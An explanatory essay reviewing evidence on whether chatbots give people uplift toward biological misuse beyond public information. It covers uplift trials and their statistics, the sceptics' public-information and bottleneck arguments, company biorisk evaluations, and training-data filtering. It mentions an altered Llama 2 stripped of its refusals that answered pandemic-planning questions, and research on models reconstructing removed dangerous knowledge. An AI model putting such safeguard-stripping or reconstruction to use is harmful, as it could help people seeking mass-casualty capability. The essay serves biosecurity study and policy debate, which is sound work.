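# Do chatbots add anything to public information? Evidence from studies of biological misuse

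## What does "uplift beyond public information" mean?

Biological misuse is the deliberate use of living organisms, or of toxins that organisms make, to cause disease or death. Since about 2023, researchers, governments and AI companies have argued over whether chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini make such misuse easier. Much of what chatbots can tell people about biology comes from papers, textbooks and websites that people could already read, so it is unclear what chatbots add. Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much better people do at a task with a chatbot than comparable people do without one. Trials have given mixed results, partly because they have tested different people on different tasks.

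Biology is the main test case for uplift studies. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 specialists who run such studies, and biology was the most common subject among the studies they discussed. The science is unusually open, since biologists publish their methods along with their findings, and the possible harm is unusually large. Anthropic explains in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that it puts biology first because a virus can spread far beyond its first target, and because laboratory materials and equipment have become cheaper and easier to get, so knowledge and skill may now make up more of the remaining barrier. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the news site Transformer, for *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026), that there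 have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history. That is too few to show whether lack of knowledge is what usually stops people, so researchers run experiments.

A chatbot runs on a language model. Developers train the model on an enormous body of text, much of it public, by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well. They then train it further to answer questions and decline some of them. The finished model can reproduce a fact stated in one document, or produce an answer that draws on many documents and appears in none of them, but it doesn't keep a library of those documents to consult. Many chatbots now also search the web and draw on the pages they find. Public information can therefore reach the user through training or a live search, and neither requires anything secret.

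### Compared with what?

An effect is always relative to some alternative. Ben Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026) gives the example of drug trials, where the same drug can look good against a placebo and useless against the treatment that patients would otherwise have had. Both results can be correct because the trials compare the drug with different alternatives.

A chatbot's uplift is measured against whatever the same person would have used without it. Researchers call this the baseline, and in most studies of biological misuse it is the internet with AI tools blocked. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines it as ordinary web search, open literature and community forums (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The *Beam Model Technical Report*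 (2026) uses a different baseline. It describes the Beam model's contribution to biological-weapons capability as "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline", meaning AI models that anyone can already download and run. A model that adds nothing beyond those models could still add a good deal to a web search.

Marginal risk is a broader term that often appears beside uplift. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, use it for the risk that openly released models add beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already pose. Uplift concerns how well people do at a task, while marginal risk also depends on how many people would try, what other obstacles they face and how well society defends itself. A large uplift on one task therefore need not mean a large marginal risk.

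Even specialists use "uplift" in different ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists some of them: the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI institute applies the word to bad actors and real-world harm, and OpenAI has used it for one model's improvement over its predecessor, with no human user involved. Paskov and colleagues add that "uplift study" is a misnomer, since some of these studies find no improvement.

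### A trial with two arms

Ideally, a study would have the same person attempt the same task twice, once with a chatbot and once without, starting fresh each time. But people remember what they learned the first time, so studies usually recruit a group and randomly assign each person to use either the internet alone or the internet plus chatbots. If the groups are large enough, random assignment will spread talent, patience and schooling fairly evenly between them, and a difference in results that is too big for luck to explain must come from the chatbots.

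Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a trial of this kind in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (An LLM, or large language model, is what a chatbot runs on.) The team assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus chatbots. For the internet-only group, they blocked AI services on the devices and on the network, including the AI summaries in search results. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from. The participants knew whether they had a chatbot, because there is no placebo for one.

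Keeping the arms separate is harder than in medicine. A specialist whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected much more cheating than in a drug trial, where patients in the control group can hardly get the drug themselves. When people in the internet arm use AI, a helpful chatbot tends to look less helpful than it was. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of the 76 people in the internet arm admitted occasionally using AI tools, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

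### One result, three numbers

Suppose 5 of 100 people succeed at a task with the internet and 15 of 100 succeed with a chatbot. There are three common ways to express the gap.

The difference is 15% − 5% = 10 percentage points.

The risk ratio is one success rate divided by the other, 0.15 / 0.05 = 3.0. ("Risk" is the statistician's word for the chance of any outcome, welcome or not.)

The odds ratio compares successes per failure instead of successes per person. The odds are 15/85 ≈ 0.1765 with the chatbot and 5/95 ≈ 0.0526 without it, so the odds ratio is 0.1765 / 0.0526 ≈ 3.4.

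All three are correct, and each leaves something out, as a few more invented results make plain.

| Success with the internet → with a chatbot | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% → 15% | 10 points | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 60% → 70% | 10 points | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.5% → 1.5% | 1 point | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 30% → 90% | 60 points | 3.0 | 21 |

Reported alone, a rise of 10 percentage points could mean that success tripled or that it rose slightly from an already high level, and a threefold rise could mean one, ten or sixty extra successes per hundred people. The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when success is rare but much larger when success is common, and readers often mistake it for a risk ratio. For example, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with chatbots were 4.16 times "more accurate" than people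 without, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is still a large gain, but the ratio of the two rates is nearer 3.4.

The risk ratio also breaks down when nobody in the internet arm succeeds, because its denominator is then zero. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends the ratio as the main measure of uplift and treats an infinite value as a warning that the chatbot has made something newly possible. That is right in principle, but in a small trial the value may be infinite only by chance. If one person in five could do the task without the chatbot, a group of ten would still have no successes about one time in ten.

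### Intervals, power and rare successes

If the invented trial were repeated with 200 new people, the counts would differ a little. A 95% confidence interval shows how much this variation could affect the result. It is a range calculated by a method that would contain the true value in 95% of repeated trials. For 5 and 15 successes, the interval around the risk ratio of 3.0 runs from roughly 1.1 to 7.9, so the data are consistent with a chatbot that barely raises the success rate and with one that raises it nearly eightfold. With only 20 people in each arm, and 1 and 3 successes, the ratio is still 3.0 but the interval runs from about 0.3 to 26. That interval includes 1, the value for no effect, which is what people usually mean by "no significant difference", but it also includes very large effects.

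Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If the true success rates are 5% without a chatbot and 15% with one, a trial with 100 people in each arm will detect the difference about two times in three. Reaching the customary 80% power takes around 140 people per arm. If the task is harder and the true rates are 0.5% and 1.5%, the chatbot still triples success, but a trial needs about 1,550 people per arm for the same power. How much a trial can reveal depends more on the number of successes than on the number of participants, so a task that almost nobody completes provides almost no information about uplift, even if participants spend many weeks on it.

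Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with chatbots on their main measure, a sequence of three laboratory tasks. About 75 people per arm would have given them 90% power to detect that gap. The tasks proved much harder than expected. Five people succeeded in the internet arm and four in the chatbot arm, which gives a risk ratio of 0.79 with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The team later calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

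How much this matters depends on the purpose of the study. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in this field a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. They want 95% power, and they want researchers who claim that a model is safe to show that any effect falls within limits set in advance, rather than merely report that they found no significant effect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that a study can aim to describe how people work with AI and where the help fails, and that statistical power matters less for that purpose. This is fair, but although close observation can show how a chatbot helps someone, it cannot measure how much it helps, which is mostly what the dispute over public information is about.

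### Which people, which tasks

Most trials recruit novices, people with little or no experience of laboratory biology, though each team defines the term differently. Hong and colleagues allowed at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. For biology, Gupta and colleagues required at least one relevant college-level course and excluded anyone who had finished a degree in the field. Zhang and colleagues included people with backgrounds in English and philosophy. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, points out that researchers cannot recruit terrorists. They therefore have to guess which of terrorists' traits matter most.

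Trained people start from a higher baseline than novices, so a chatbot may add proportionately less to what they can do. Yet *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that even a modest gain for a well-equipped group of specialists could matter more than a large gain for someone working alone. Finding uplift in novices, or finding none, does not establish the same result for trained people.

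Tasks differ at least as much. In silico tasks, such as answering questions about a failed experiment or writing a plan for experts to grade, are done entirely on a computer or on paper. In a wet lab, people handle cells, liquids and equipment, and the result either works or does not. The same review advises against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests, computer work and laboratory work.

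Part of the reason is tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by practice or by watching others. Anthropic's examples are the subtle visual cues that show how a reaction is going and the steps of a procedure that everyone in a laboratory knows but nobody has recorded. A person can read every textbook on measuring small volumes of liquid and still measure them badly. The boundary is not sharp, because some knowledge that people call tacit may already be written down in scattered pieces. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, suggested to Transformer that people may call it tacit only because no human can hold so many pieces in mind without years of experience.

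### Three questions about a public fact

People who say that a chatbot only repeats public information tend to conflate whether a fact is public, whether a particular user would have found it without the chatbot, and whether having it changes what that user can do.

Whether information is public, whether a particular person would find it, and whether it would help her succeed are separate questions. For example, a home baker's loaves keep collapsing, and the explanation is in an old journal of cereal chemistry. Anyone can prove that the explanation is public by producing the article. To find it, though, the baker would have to guess that such a journal exists, search in its vocabulary, and recognise the right explanation among a dozen wrong ones on baking forums. Even then, her bread may still collapse, because the remedy depends on judging the dough by feel or because her oven was the trouble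 from the start.

Each question needs different evidence. A literature search can establish that a fact is public. Only a study that includes a group with internet access but no chatbot can show how often people find such facts on their own, and a written test is usually enough to measure that. To learn whether the fact changes what people can do, researchers have to let both this group and the chatbot group attempt the task, then count how many in each succeed.

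## Why do sceptics say that chatbots add little to what is already public?

The best-known sceptical argument starts from how developers make language models. Written out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Language models learn their biology from public text.
2. Anyone with an internet connection already has that text.
3. So a chatbot gives nobody an ability that they lacked before.
4. So restricting what chatbots tell people about biology prevents no harm.

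Few people say outright that chatbots add little to what is already public, but official bodies have come close. In January 2024 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which the US Congress had set up, judged that language models did not significantly raise the risk of a biological weapon, because they "do not provide new information" beyond what is on the internet. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the passage to support a similar conclusion. The idea also appears in some AI laws, which make an exception for public information, and in 2026 companies were still describing their models' answers as reflecting public sources.

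### Where the argument breaks

The sceptics are usually right about Step 1, which concerns only whether a fact is public. It does not hold for models trained on confidential research, but the dispute has mostly been about chatbots that learned from papers and websites.

Step 2 is true if "has" means only that nothing stops people from reading the text, but often false if it means that they have found the part they need. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejects step 2 even in the weaker sense. He writes that genomes are free to download, but that certain key steps and a great deal of practical know-how have never been available through Google. He understandably gives no examples, so outsiders cannot check this. He also doesn't explain how a model trained largely on public text acquired such know-how. Most likely, it pieces the know-how together from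 scattered sources, in which case the assembled know-how was not public even though the sources were.

Step 3 does not follow from the first two. To reach it, a sceptic has to add a claim about people, either that they would find for themselves whatever the chatbot would have told them or that the information would not have helped them. Programming is the usual counterexample. Free tutorials have long explained how to build a website, yet many people who never worked through one now have a website because they asked a chatbot to make it. Biology may be different, and a trial might find that novices with a search engine do just as well as novices with a chatbot. Step 3 would then be true of that task, but because of the trial's evidence rather than steps 1 and 2.

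Step 4 also assumes that findings about current models will hold for later ones, because a rule passed this year will mostly govern models that do not exist yet. In April 2024 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, published *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*, which presents the early fears about chatbots as a lesson in premature regulation. It cites the biotechnology commission and two trials from that winter, by RAND and OpenAI, that found little or no gain from the chatbots of the day. Findings about GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, were a poor guide to the models a law would have to cover two years later, though ITIF fairly complained that people had proposed rules before anyone had compared chatbots with the internet.

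Step 4 can also be true when step 3 is false. If a chatbot helps people, but they can download an equally good open-weight model for free, restricting the chatbot may achieve little. The harm then comes from AI, and the restriction fails regardless of what people can find in libraries or through search engines.

### Two studies with nobody on the internet alone

The public-information argument became prominent in 2023 as a reply to two studies from the same group of researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and SecureBio. The earlier one, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023), describes a classroom exercise. ("Dual-use" describes knowledge that can be used for good or harm.) Three groups of three or four people with no scientific training had one hour to ask chatbots, including GPT-4, how someone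 might cause a pandemic. The groups produced the names of candidate viruses and the outline of a plan. Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identified such agents.

They acknowledged that the exercise was qualitative, that they had kept no detailed records of prompts, and that the chatbots of the time could not yet walk a non-expert through the whole process. They had no group working without a chatbot, and participants could use search engines on their own devices during the hour, so the exercise cannot show how far the students would have got with search alone.

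The team accepted step 1 and based a policy on it. They reasoned that a model cannot disclose what it never learned, so developers should remove the most dangerous publications from the training data. They guessed that this would mean removing less than 1% of the papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. People who share the sceptics' view of where models get their knowledge can therefore draw the opposite conclusion about whether to restrict the models.

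Later that year, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) reported a larger exercise. Seventeen people, ranging from complete non-experts to graduate students in biology, spent one to three hours questioning two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta (weights are the numbers that make up a trained model). The original version nearly always refused openly malicious requests, while an altered version rarely refused. The researchers marked the conversations against a private checklist of the information a person would need. Nobody collected all of it, though one participant came close. Again, there was no comparison group using the internet alone, and participants could search the web as they went.

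Whenever participants had missed an item on the checklist, the researchers put the question to the altered model themselves, and each time it could answer if asked correctly. They took this as evidence of what the model could do. It is also evidence that a chatbot can have the same drawback as a library, since the participants missed information that was in the model because they did not know what to ask. They also lost time to invented facts and references. The researchers reported that the model could lead a user through the material in half an hour, provided that the user could "recognize and ignore inaccurate responses". Novices searching the web already find it hard to recognise the right answer among wrong ones.

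Critics on online forums focused on the missing comparison in the autumn of 2023. The most thorough of them argued that a model adds to the danger only if it supplies something people cannot easily get elsewhere, and if lacking that thing is a real obstacle to making a weapon. A chatbot that explains gunpowder does not meet the first condition, because an encyclopaedia explains it too. This critic also checked the biological references in a policy paper that warned against releasing powerful open models, and found that the only experimental support was the one-hour classroom exercise.

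The same critic imagined that web search had arrived only in 2020. Researchers could then have given volunteers a search engine, noted that they found alarming things, and called for a ban on search engines. This criticism of the study design is hard to answer, because if every participant has the tool, the tool will appear to have helped whether or not it added anything.

However, it does not show that search would have done as well. The critic thought so because a few Google searches turned up most of what the students had found. But the critic had just read the paper and knew which facts to look for. The searches show that the facts were public, but they provide very little evidence about whether a student starting from nothing would have found them in an hour.

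### How the researchers answered

In a revised version of their paper, Gopal and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that models provide "otherwise unattainable" information. They had claimed that models help people judge quickly whether an idea is feasible, by explaining complicated subjects simply and saving them from reading dozens of pages. People constantly ask chatbots for things they could have looked up, and the researchers thought that the ease of asking would affect what people attempt.

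In the forum discussion, one member of the team granted that, without an internet arm, the study did not show that the models of 2023 increased the risk. But the researcher said that sceptics who argue from public information overlook that people use a chatbot because it behaves like a cheap expert who will answer follow-up questions. The researcher then asked the sceptics whether they would bet that language models would have almost no effect on drug research and ordinary biology over the next three to ten years.

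Professional biologists have the internet too, so if step 3 followed from steps 1 and 2, chatbots would be useless to scientists, and hardly anyone believes that. The critic replied that harmful and harmless work raise mostly the same questions, so a tutor in dangerous biology adds little to a tutor in biology, which nobody was proposing to ban. That may well be right, but it is an objection to restrictions, and the critic who makes it accepts that the tutor helps.

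### From a missing control group to marginal risk

In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues turned the demand for a comparison into a general method. Their framework for marginal risk has six parts. Analysts should

- describe the threat and who would carry it out;
- establish how large the risk already is without open models;
- describe the defences that already exist;
- give evidence of what the models add;
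- consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition;
- state their assumptions and uncertainties.

A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia is their example of a risk that merely duplicates an existing one.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven published analyses of misuse and found six incomplete. The paper by Gopal and colleagues lacked four of the framework's six parts, including the existing risk and the evidence of what models add. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong, but cannot on its own show that open models make society less safe.

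One of the framework's worked examples counts against the sceptics, although the framework is sometimes taken to favour them. People have long been able to make fake sexual images of others with Photoshop, but this took skill that most people lacked. Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models added considerably to the risk, partly because they made the job much easier for people without expertise. By the same reasoning, the existence of a journal article would not show that a chatbot adds no risk in biology.

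Later in 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, reached a firmer-sounding conclusion in its review of the case for and against open-weight models. The review's *Public Safety* section stated that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear tasks relative to open sources on the internet. Yet earlier in the same section, NTIA had called the comparison between open models and sources such as search engines "unclear", which fits the evidence of the time better. NTIA also warned that future models might pose risks if developers trained them on confidential or specially selected data, or if the models became much better at reasoning through several steps.

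Peppin and colleagues wrote the fullest sceptical review, first released as a preprint in December 2024. They found only four studies of whether language models help people gather information and plan an attack, and three had compared chatbots with the internet. RAND's trial of 45 people and OpenAI's trial of 100 found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for its Claude 3 model but did not make clear whether the result was significant. The contractor Gryphon Scientific took part in all three. Peppin and colleagues called this research "nascent" and concluded that the available evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biological risk.

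That was a reasonable description of the literature in 2024. But the review sometimes says that nobody had shown an effect and sometimes that there was no meaningful effect, and three trials of this size could support only the first claim. The review was also not wholly independent of the earlier framework, since Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani helped write both papers. The reviewers wrote that it "would be irresponsible" to dismiss the possibility of harm on the basis of their findings. The three trials used GPT-4 and its contemporaries, which were long out of date by the end of 2026.

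### Was information ever the obstacle?

Many sceptics also argue that people who want to cause mass harm with biology fail because they lack practical skills, materials and equipment, or that hardly anyone wants to cause such harm. On this view, more information from any source would make little difference. The forum critic compared biological weapons with atomic bombs, arguing that governments control refined uranium instead of censoring physics textbooks because it works better.

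Peppin and colleagues develop this bottleneck argument by pointing out that information comes early in a long chain, and that nobody is harmed until someone has done difficult laboratory work and released the result. They knew of no study that had traced the effect of better information to the later stages. They also cite estimates that only 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and materials. Gopal and colleagues use the same figure to make the opposite point, that "as many as 30,000" researchers already have the laboratory skills for one such task.

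The public-information argument and the bottleneck argument are easy to treat as one. Kapoor and colleagues combine them in a single footnote, which cites the RAND and OpenAI trials as evidence that chatbots add little information, then adds that information might not be a major barrier anyway. NTIA also makes both arguments on a single page. A sceptic can hold both, with the bottleneck argument as a fallback. But if information is not a bottleneck, it makes little difference whether it is public, and a chatbot that revealed real secrets would be nearly as harmless as one that recited a textbook. Anyone who is reassured that the information is already public, or who would object to a laboratory publishing its secrets, is assuming that information matters.

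The two arguments also call for different evidence. If a trial finds that people write much better plans with a chatbot than with a search engine, that is strong evidence against the public-information argument. If it finds no difference, the public-information argument gains support. Both results are little evidence either way on the bottleneck argument, because nobody in the trial had to make anything. Testing that argument requires a trial in which people do hands-on work.

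Amodei describes the bottleneck argument as a retreat. He says sceptics claimed in 2023 that everything was on Google, then argued that models could not help anyone through the whole process once models began to provide more than Google for some steps, which he dates to the end of that year. Some sceptics may have changed their argument in this way, but his account oversimplifies the debate. The forum critic made both objections together in 2023, before the supposed retreat, and Kapoor and colleagues and NTIA did the same in 2024. Amodei's date is also hard to reconcile with NTIA's 2024 verdict, though he was referring to some steps and NTIA to the tasks in general.

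Amodei responds to the bottleneck argument that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested substantial uplift in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". In the essay, he does not say which measurements he means or what counted as success. Hong and colleagues ran a laboratory trial with models from the same period, and their results are compatible with a doubling on the trial's own tasks but make a tripling look unlikely.

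### What company tests leave out

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (June 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research group Epoch AI examined what eight AI developers had published about their tests for biological risk. Four of them, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had apparently published nothing. Among the others, the most common test was a set of questions that a computer could mark, which made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A model that does badly on such questions probably poses little risk, but a high score is much harder to interpret because the questions leave out so much of what makes real laboratory work difficult.

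The companies often described their other tests in too little detail to judge. For its Claude Opus 4 model, Anthropic ran a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and it treated a fivefold improvement over the internet baseline as a sign of significant additional risk. The baseline score was 25%, so a fivefold improvement would require a score of 125%, and Anthropic did not state whether scores could go above 100%.

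Ho and Berg singled out two objections that the tests did not fully address. One is that laboratory work depends on tacit physical skill, which a written test cannot measure. The other is that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble without attracting attention. They were not convinced that either objection was decisive. Expert virologists did not seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles, though its importance remains in dispute. Many people also already have access to suitable laboratories. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that chatbots could enable amateurs, but that the risk was hard to rule out. They therefore thought Anthropic was largely justified in putting stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

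They expected trials in real laboratories to help, but not to settle the debate. Such a trial can overstate the danger if the task is too easy or if the organisers provide equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. It can understate the danger if it is much shorter than a real attempt, or if the volunteers care less about succeeding than an attacker would.

Amodei thinks the best objection, which he says he has rarely heard, is about motive. Most people who want to kill strangers are disturbed and impatient, and a project that takes months and may well infect them might not appeal to them even with a chatbot guiding every step. He calls this "very flimsy protection", since some terrorists plan patiently and a single one could be enough. He also thinks that skill and malice have so far tended not to occur in the same person, because someone able to do the work usually has a long training,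 a career and a lot to lose. A chatbot that supplied the skill would weaken the link between having the skill and having so much to lose.

Information may also affect motive. If Gopal and colleagues are right that ease and apparent feasibility affect behaviour, an encouraging hour with a chatbot could lead someone to attempt something they would otherwise have dismissed as impossible. Uplift trials cannot detect this, because volunteers attempt the task researchers set them.

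## What can a chatbot do with public text that a search engine cannot?

Anyone who says that people would have found the information anyway is making a claim about a whole series of steps. Before a published fact can help someone, she has to

1. realise that a fact of this kind would matter;
2. know what to search for, often in the vocabulary of a trade or science that is not her own;
3. find a document that states the fact;
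4. judge whether the document is right;
5. combine the fact with others that she needs;
6. fit the result to her own case.

She also has to get through all six steps before she gives up or the answer stops being useful. Search engines are very good at finding documents. They help a little with choosing words, by matching loose or misspelt queries, and with judging results, by ranking well-regarded sites above obscure ones. They leave most of the other work to the person. A chatbot can help with all six steps, though not equally well. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, speaking to Transformer, described the difference as typing a question and getting an assembled answer, "versus trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself".

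### Public facts that nobody has connected

The library scholar Patrick Wilson pointed out in *Public Knowledge, Private Ignorance* (1977) that a discovery in a hundred-year-old record may still be public knowledge, even if nobody alive has looked at the record. Public knowledge can therefore include things that no living person knows.

Public text can imply conclusions that no document states. The information scientist Don Swanson gave the classic example in *Fish oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986). People with Raynaud's syndrome lose circulation in their fingers and toes in the cold. One group of medical papers reported that these patients' blood tends to be unusually thick, and a separate group reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. Together, the papers suggested that fish oil might relieve Raynaud's syndrome, but the two groups hardly cited each other,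 and nobody had drawn the conclusion in print before Swanson.

Swanson called such links undiscovered public knowledge. *The enacted fate of undiscovered public knowledge* (Spasser, 1997) describes the writings on either side of a link as logically related but "bibliographically noninteractive". In *Forgotten and undiscovered knowledge*, nearly two decades after Swanson's paper, David Bawden still expected finding such knowledge to be a major challenge for decades to come.

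A search engine could have returned any of the medical papers, but not the connection between them, because no page stated it. Someone had to suspect a link, read both sets of papers and put their findings together. Even then, the result was only a promising idea that doctors would have to test on patients.

### A problem with houseplants

Suppose a woman moves house in October, and by February the leaves of her houseplants have gone brown at the tips. The cause is the water softener in her new home. Most household softeners remove the minerals that make water hard and add sodium in their place, which builds up in potting soil and harms the plants.

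Suppose softened water is turning the tips of a woman's houseplant leaves brown. She types "houseplant leaves brown tips" into a search engine. The results list too much water, too little water, dry air, draughts and fertiliser as causes, and each is the right answer for some plants. She waters less for a month, then buys a humidifier. Plenty of gardening pages warn against softened water, and she could find one in seconds by searching for "softened water" and "houseplants", but only someone who already suspected the softener would search for that. Even if she found such a page by luck, she might not know that she had a softener, or that many houses have one tap that bypasses it.

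With a chatbot, she describes the whole situation: the same plants did well for years, she moved in October, the windows face the same way, and the browning began around Christmas. The chatbot compares the usual causes with what changed in the move, ranks heating and water among the most likely, and asks whether the new house has a water softener. She remembers a bag of salt in a cupboard. When she asks which tap to use instead, the chatbot explains how to find an unsoftened one. It also tells her, without being asked, to flush the old soil with unsoftened water because the sodium is still in it.

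Every fact in that conversation was already on the web. The chatbot helped by bringing up the softener and relating the advice to her own taps. A gardening forum might have done the same within a day or two, if her post had been as detailed and someone knowledgeable had replied. The chatbot could also have been wrong. If dry winter air was the cause, an equally fluent reply about softeners would have wasted another month. She could test the advice by changing the water for only one plant, but she would have to think of doing so.

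### Facts stored during training

The simplest thing a chatbot can do is return a fact stated in a document, which researchers call retrieval. It can do this from training alone. Training adjusts the model's parameters each time a statement appears in the text, so a statement that appears only once may have almost no effect on them.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues measured how a model's accuracy varies with the number of relevant documents in its training data. For each of thousands of trivia questions, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer. For a question about where Dante was born, these were the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, the largest open model they tested, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such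 documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

The team checked whether questions about rare facts were simply harder. People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on these questions, while the models did worst. The team also trained a smaller model twice, the second time after removing the documents relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the training text. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. This is good evidence that the number of relevant documents causes the difference. The count is rough, though, because only a third of the counted documents that the researchers sampled and read contained enough information to answer the question.

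Larger models recalled rare facts better, but accuracy rose slowly with size. Extending the trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that BLOOM, which had 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), would need more than a quintillion to match people on rare facts. Later models have improved a lot without growing nearly that much, but *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes persistent failures on facts that seldom appear in training text.

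A chatbot is least likely to reproduce from training a detail that appeared only once, in an obscure journal, which gives sceptics some support. But a fact can be common in the training text and still be new to the person asking. Many pages mention that softened water contains sodium, but the woman with the houseplants had never read one. Specialists have probably written down much of what separates them from beginners many times, mostly for one another.

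### Looking things up

Stored facts matter less when a chatbot can search the web. The system turns the user's description into search queries, fetches pages and gives the model extracts from them, which the model uses to write an answer.

Kandpal and colleagues tested the last part of this process by giving models the Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer, and the weakness on rare facts disappeared. In a more realistic version, a keyword search picked three paragraphs, which might not contain the answer. Accuracy still rose, most of all for rare facts, although the search was slightly more likely to miss those facts.

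In such a system, a search engine still finds the text. The chatbot turns a layperson's description into search terms and then reads the results, which can matter as much as finding them. The Transformer writer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in a free public database and understood little of what came back. The writer thought a chatbot could have explained the terms, but that doing anything with them would still have taken an exhausting amount of work. In one biology trial, the organisers gave participants the key paper for a task, so they didn't have to search for it but still had to complete the other steps.

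### Answers that no document states

A chatbot can also interpolate, combining what many documents say into an answer that none of them states. The user can usually follow how the pieces fit together, because the model works from several extracts in its context or writes out a chain of reasoning from stored facts.

A model can also combine facts during training, where nobody can see it happen. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) further trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, on thousands of short statements. Each gave the approximate distance or direction between a well-known city and an unnamed place with a label such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the unnamed place, so no single statement revealed much about where the place was. When the researchers asked which city the label stood for, the model named it correctly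 56% of the time on average. It could also answer questions about the place, such as what people eat there, although the new training text contained only distances and directions.

When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements into the conversation and asked the same questions, GPT-3.5 essentially failed. It had apparently worked out the location while learning from the statements. A search engine could not have produced the answer from the same collection, because no page in it named the city. The team got similar results with hidden arithmetic rules and biased coins. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task given to both.

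Treutlein and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could reconstruct dangerous knowledge that its developers had removed from the training text, using hints that remained elsewhere. The ability was unreliable even on simple puzzles with specially written training statements, and they thought it unlikely that the models of the time could do the same with anything complicated enough to be a safety concern. Chatbots now routinely reason in writing before answering, but the researchers did not allow this. The experiment therefore tested an unusually hard way of combining facts, and is little evidence of how well a current chatbot does when it can read several papers and work through them step by step.

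By late 2026 models also produce results that appear in no source, such as proofs of previously unproved mathematical statements, so it is no longer accurate to say that they only interpolate. However, the case for uplift does not depend on this. All six steps concern published facts, and a model that never produced anything new could still help with each of them.

### Removing a subject from the training text

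Soice and colleagues proposed in 2023 that developers should leave the most dangerous papers out of the training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Their results also show which parts of a chatbot's ability come from having learned a subject. The team trained several mid-sized models from scratch on the same amount of text. For some models, they first filtered out documents about biology that people might misuse. The strictest filter removed 8% to 10% of all documents.

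They then tested the models on a public set of biology questions that experts had written as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. To make the test harder to guess, the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a format in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. In this format, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

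O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract with the question. Filtering had removed their knowledge of the subject, but they could still understand text about it. This supports Soice and colleagues' reasoning about stored facts, and it shows why filtering offers less protection when a chatbot can search the web.

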